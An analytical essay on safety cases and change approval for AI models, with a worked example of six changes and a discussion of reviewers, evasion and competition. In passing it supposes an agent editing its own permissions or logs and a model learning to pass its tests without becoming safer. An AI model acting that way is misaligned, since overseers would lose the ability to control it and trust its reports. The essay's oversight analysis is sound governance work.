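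Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI start too late. In aviation and defence, engineers begin the case during development and maintain it until they retire the equipment. An aircraft's safety depends on many design decisions, and test flights are only part of the evidence for it. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model passed its tests. The criticism seems fair, and the Nimrod showed what can happen when people try to justify something they have already built. The criticism applies less after release, since Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing and Buhl and colleagues require a new case.

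When an AI system changes, someone has to work out which evidence in its safety case is no longer valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and concluded that developers should regenerate claims and evidence as a system changes, and track which version each belongs to. Under a more specific rule in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), the company records the exact model, prompt, tools and permissions behind each test result, and how heavily the result depends on each of them. The size of a change then determines what happens to the result.

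| How much the result depends on the changed part | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | A person checks that it still holds | Repeat the test | The result no longer counts |
| Moderately | Nothing | A person checks that it still holds | Repeat the test |
| Slightly | Nothing | Nothing | A person checks that it still holds |

If a result stops counting, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and whoever authorised the system has to review the authorisation. Srivastava has not tested the scheme on a real system. The scheme relies on the company to judge the size of its own changes, and it does not model the effect of many tiny changes. Srivastava advises companies to set their own limit for these.

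*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives similar advice for embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines. It recommends an impact analysis for every change that affects safety, including fine-tuning, recalibrated sensors and new tools. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, but a change to the robot's body or to the hazards around it may need a new evaluation of the whole system. The paper also advises developers not to release an update just because it raises an average benchmark score. This advice is more about what to test than who decides, so on its own it amounts to self-screening.

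### Worked example: six changes to one model

The following example is invented. A company sells a general-purpose model as a chatbot and as an agent, which can use software and carry out tasks on its own. An outside reviewer has accepted a safety case with four claims:

1. Ability: the model cannot carry out a major cyberattack without expert help.
2. Filters: the model knows enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, but filters block nearly all such requests.
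3. Conduct: the model follows its instructions and does not mislead the people who supervise it.
4. Access: the agent can alter only test copies of software, so its mistakes cannot damage a live service.

The evidence for the ability claim allows for 10% more training than the company planned. The company now wants to make six changes.

| Change | Claim it touches | Can the company undo it? | Rule that fits |
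|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the system prompt | Conduct, and filters if the prompt tells the model what to refuse | Yes, in minutes | Approval in advance for edits that pass a fixed set of tests |
| Add a reward signal | Conduct, and perhaps filters | It can restore the old model in about a day, but cannot take back advice | At-risk work: train now, but use the model only after approval |
| Loosen the misuse filter for some customers | Filters | It can restore the filter, but customers keep what they have learned | Prior approval of the group and of how the company vets it |
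| Give the agent write access to live systems | Access | It can withdraw the permission, but perhaps not restore what the agent deleted | Prior approval, with lighter rules for actions that reverse automatically |
| Extend a training run past its planned compute | Ability | Yes, by returning to a checkpoint, unless somebody has already stolen or misused the later version | A log entry up to 10%, then a hold point |
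| Roll back to an earlier version in an emergency | Filters and conduct, because the old version may lack recent fixes | Yes | Immediate action, then notification and a review |

Edits to the prompt are easy to reverse but hard to classify. The conduct claim depends critically on the prompt, so under Srivastava's table even a tiny edit would need a person's attention and a minor one would need new tests. Running the tests by hand would be a heavy burden, but a company can automate many of them. The reviewer could therefore approve a fixed set of tests once and let the company make any edit that passes. The tests should cover all the claims and compare each new prompt with the one the reviewer originally accepted. Otherwise small losses could add up, as they could with a medical device.

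Requiring approval of the reward signal before training would achieve little. An inspector can judge a slab's reinforcement from a drawing, but nobody can reliably tell from a description of a reward signal how the trained model will behave. The useful evidence appears only after training, so it makes more sense to let the company train at its own risk and put the hold point before anyone uses the model. That includes the company's own staff, who may otherwise rely on it for research months before customers see it. A hold point also needs the right tests, which OpenAI lacked when it reviewed the GPT-4o update.

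If the company loosens the filter for some customers, such as vetted medical laboratories, it needs a different argument for the filter claim, because the original evidence came from testers who had to get past the full filter. The new argument has to rest on these customers being honest and keeping their accounts secure. Suppose the company accepts 500 laboratories with 20 users each, and the chance that any one user is malicious or has a stolen account is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one such user is then about 63%, compared with about 10% for 50 laboratories. The reviewer should therefore approve a maximum number of users as well as the vetting process. The company could then add customers up to that limit with a log entry.

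Write access covers actions that differ in how easily they can be undone. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into those with no outside effect, those that reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that nobody can reverse. The company could get approval for the agent to install new code where the system keeps the old copy, while a person still approves any deletion of customer data. Test results alone are weak support for broader approval. If the agent completes 60 trial jobs without breaking a rule, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 6%, and at that rate an agent doing 100 jobs a day would break a rule about six times daily. The permission system, which is outside the model, should therefore enforce the limits. An agent might also change its own permissions or logs, so the company should prevent it from editing either.

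The longer training run raises the question of whether the reviewer approved an amount of compute or a level of ability. Compute is easy to count, but the claim is about ability, and a model could become dangerous before it reached the planned compute or remain harmless well beyond it. The approval should therefore limit both, as Salvador's scheme does by comparing test results with the forecast. A long run approaches its planned limit slowly, so the company has time to apply before it gets there, which could keep thousands of expensive chips from standing idle at the hold point. If the answer is late, the reviewer could let training continue on condition that only testers use the new version. This would no longer be reasonable once the model was capable enough that its theft, or its own behaviour during testing, would be a serious danger.

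A rollback has to happen at once, because waiting for approval would prolong the harm. But if the company has fixed a hole in its filters since the older version came out, restoring the whole older system would reopen the hole. The company could prepare by keeping one earlier model ready, testing it regularly with the current filters and asking the reviewer to approve it as a fallback.

### Where the comparison with engineering fails

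US reactor owners can judge a change against the accident analysis in the plant's safety report, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and attributes it to the speed of technical change.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case did not define severe harm either, so the reviewers had to supply a definition. Nobody could use such a case to decide whether giving the model a new tool was a deviation, because it is unclear whether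 the approved design included tools. A company can easily add the missing definitions, but agreed estimates of how likely each kind of harm is will be much harder to produce.

Another difference is that a small edit can have wide effects. An engineer can usually calculate how slightly thinner bars would affect a slab, but no comparable calculation exists for a sentence in a prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, people discover what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour depends strongly on prompts, tools and how people use it. The single line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt is one example of a small edit with wide effects. This is a problem for any rule that sorts changes by size, including Srivastava's.

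Sorting changes by their effect has a different drawback. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), an update to a high-risk system may need a new assessment under the EU AI Act if it materially changes the system's accuracy or robustness. The company can find that out only by testing the finished update. The approach that ONR expects on British nuclear sites seems to transfer better to AI. The company would ask which claim would fail if the change went as badly as possible, and use the answer to choose the category before starting work.

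Many businesses also build products on models they don't own. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so a hospital's careful safety case could apply to a system that no longer exists. Suppliers could reduce the problem by keeping old versions available and announcing new ones in advance.

Continual learning would be harder still to fit into an approval system. At present a company usually trains a model, freezes its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), tests it and releases it. A model that learned continually would change its weights while serving users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses some requests about security flaws. Many users who object have good reasons, so the assistant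 gradually learns to refuse less. Nobody proposes this change, so a reviewer has no application to consider.

The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version, re-evaluating it automatically if it exceeds those limits, logging what it has learned, and keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. None of these ideas is fully developed. A model that is tested frequently and learns from the tests might learn to pass them without becoming safer. A general-purpose model lacks the narrow job and measurable error rate that make the FDA's change plans workable. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

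### Cheap removal and fast harm

An update is easy to withdraw, which favours reviewing it afterwards, but it can do a lot of harm before it is withdrawn. In the earlier formula for the average loss from starting before approval, p[q(R + E) + (1 − q)H], easy withdrawal lowers the result and the potential for harm raises it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two of the six changes each have a 5% chance of being unsound (p), a 90% chance that a late reviewer will catch the fault and order removal (q), and a removal cost (R) of only £10,000.

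| | Reworded prompt | Write access to live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the late review (E) | £0.1m | £100m |
| Harm if the change stays (H) | £1m | £200m |
| Average cost of starting first | About £10,000 | About £5.5m |
| Longest wait worth accepting, if delay costs £50,000 a day | About five hours | 110 days |

Removal costs the same small amount in both columns, but starting before approval costs about 550 times as much for the agent. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed faulty code in August 2012. Within 45 minutes it had sent more than four million orders into the market, and it lost over $460 million, so a review the next day would have come too late. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite this as an example of severe harm from a single accepted change under ordinary oversight.

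These figures assume that an early reviewer never makes a mistake. If she catches only 60% of unsound changes, the longest wait worth accepting for the agent's access falls to 30 days. For the prompt, early review becomes worse than late review even if it takes no time, because the late reviewer can see how the model behaves with real users and so catches more.

A company can reduce E by releasing a change gradually. If the agent can initially access 1% of the live systems, so that E falls to £1 million, starting before approval costs about £1 million instead of £5.5 million. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from faults that the late reviewer would miss. Gradual release works less well for faults that appear only at full scale, or that a determined attacker would wait to exploit.

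None of this helps once a company has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy. That makes q zero, so the cost of starting first is p × H, or £10 million with the agent's figures. Approval therefore has to come before publication to have much effect. People with a copy can also remove safeguards by further training, so a reviewer should probably judge the model as if it had none.

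### Delay, reviewers, secrecy and competition

Companies will object to the delay. Belfield argued in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year each. They already assess risks while planning a run, so sharing the assessment would add little work. Salvador would save more time by having the company and regulator agree on the tests during training. These answers work well for large runs but much less well for updates, which can come every few weeks. Most updates should not have to wait for approval. In the worked example, the company could reword its prompt or roll back immediately, and could train with the new reward signal before the reviewer reached a decision.

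Reviewers' time is a more serious obstacle. The six people who examined DeepMind's case each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, and reviews of that size for each would have taken about 20 person-months. Buhl and colleagues list reviewing capacity among the unsolved challenges for developers and regulators. Checking only the claims that a change affects would save much of this effort, if the company had identified them correctly. A regulator would still need specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The experience of England's Building Safety Regulator suggests that passing the law before finding the reviewers can delay safe projects as well as unsafe ones.

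Approval also requires companies to reveal information they prefer to keep secret, and a leak could help rivals or attackers. Salvador wants regulators to have full access to the trained model, and therefore recommends strict security for the regulators' information and staff. Without such access, reviewers have to infer much of the system from published documents, as those who examined DeepMind's case did.

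Secrecy makes evasion easier too. The first difficulty Salvador lists is that a company might use an unapproved model internally. Belfield describes a way to detect undeclared training runs. An auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. The method could reveal a large run, but not a loosened filter or a new prompt. To detect those changes, a regulator would have to rely on logs, inspections and employees willing to report breaches. Salvador wants the law to protect these employees.

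One objection to approval rules is that a company that waits will lose ground to one that does not. Senator Adam Schiff used the same point to argue for regulation in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He called it a "collective action problem": companies that put safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary promises are hard to keep. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. In September the head of Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, WLRN reported. President Trump dismissed the calls.

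A national rule does not bind companies abroad. Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules, with advanced chips going only to countries that comply. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build. Until then, this objection is strongest against pausing large training runs, because a country could lose its lead during a delay of a few months. It is weaker against requiring approval for changes to filters and write access. A company that waits two weeks to loosen a filter may lose some customers, but its researchers can keep working.
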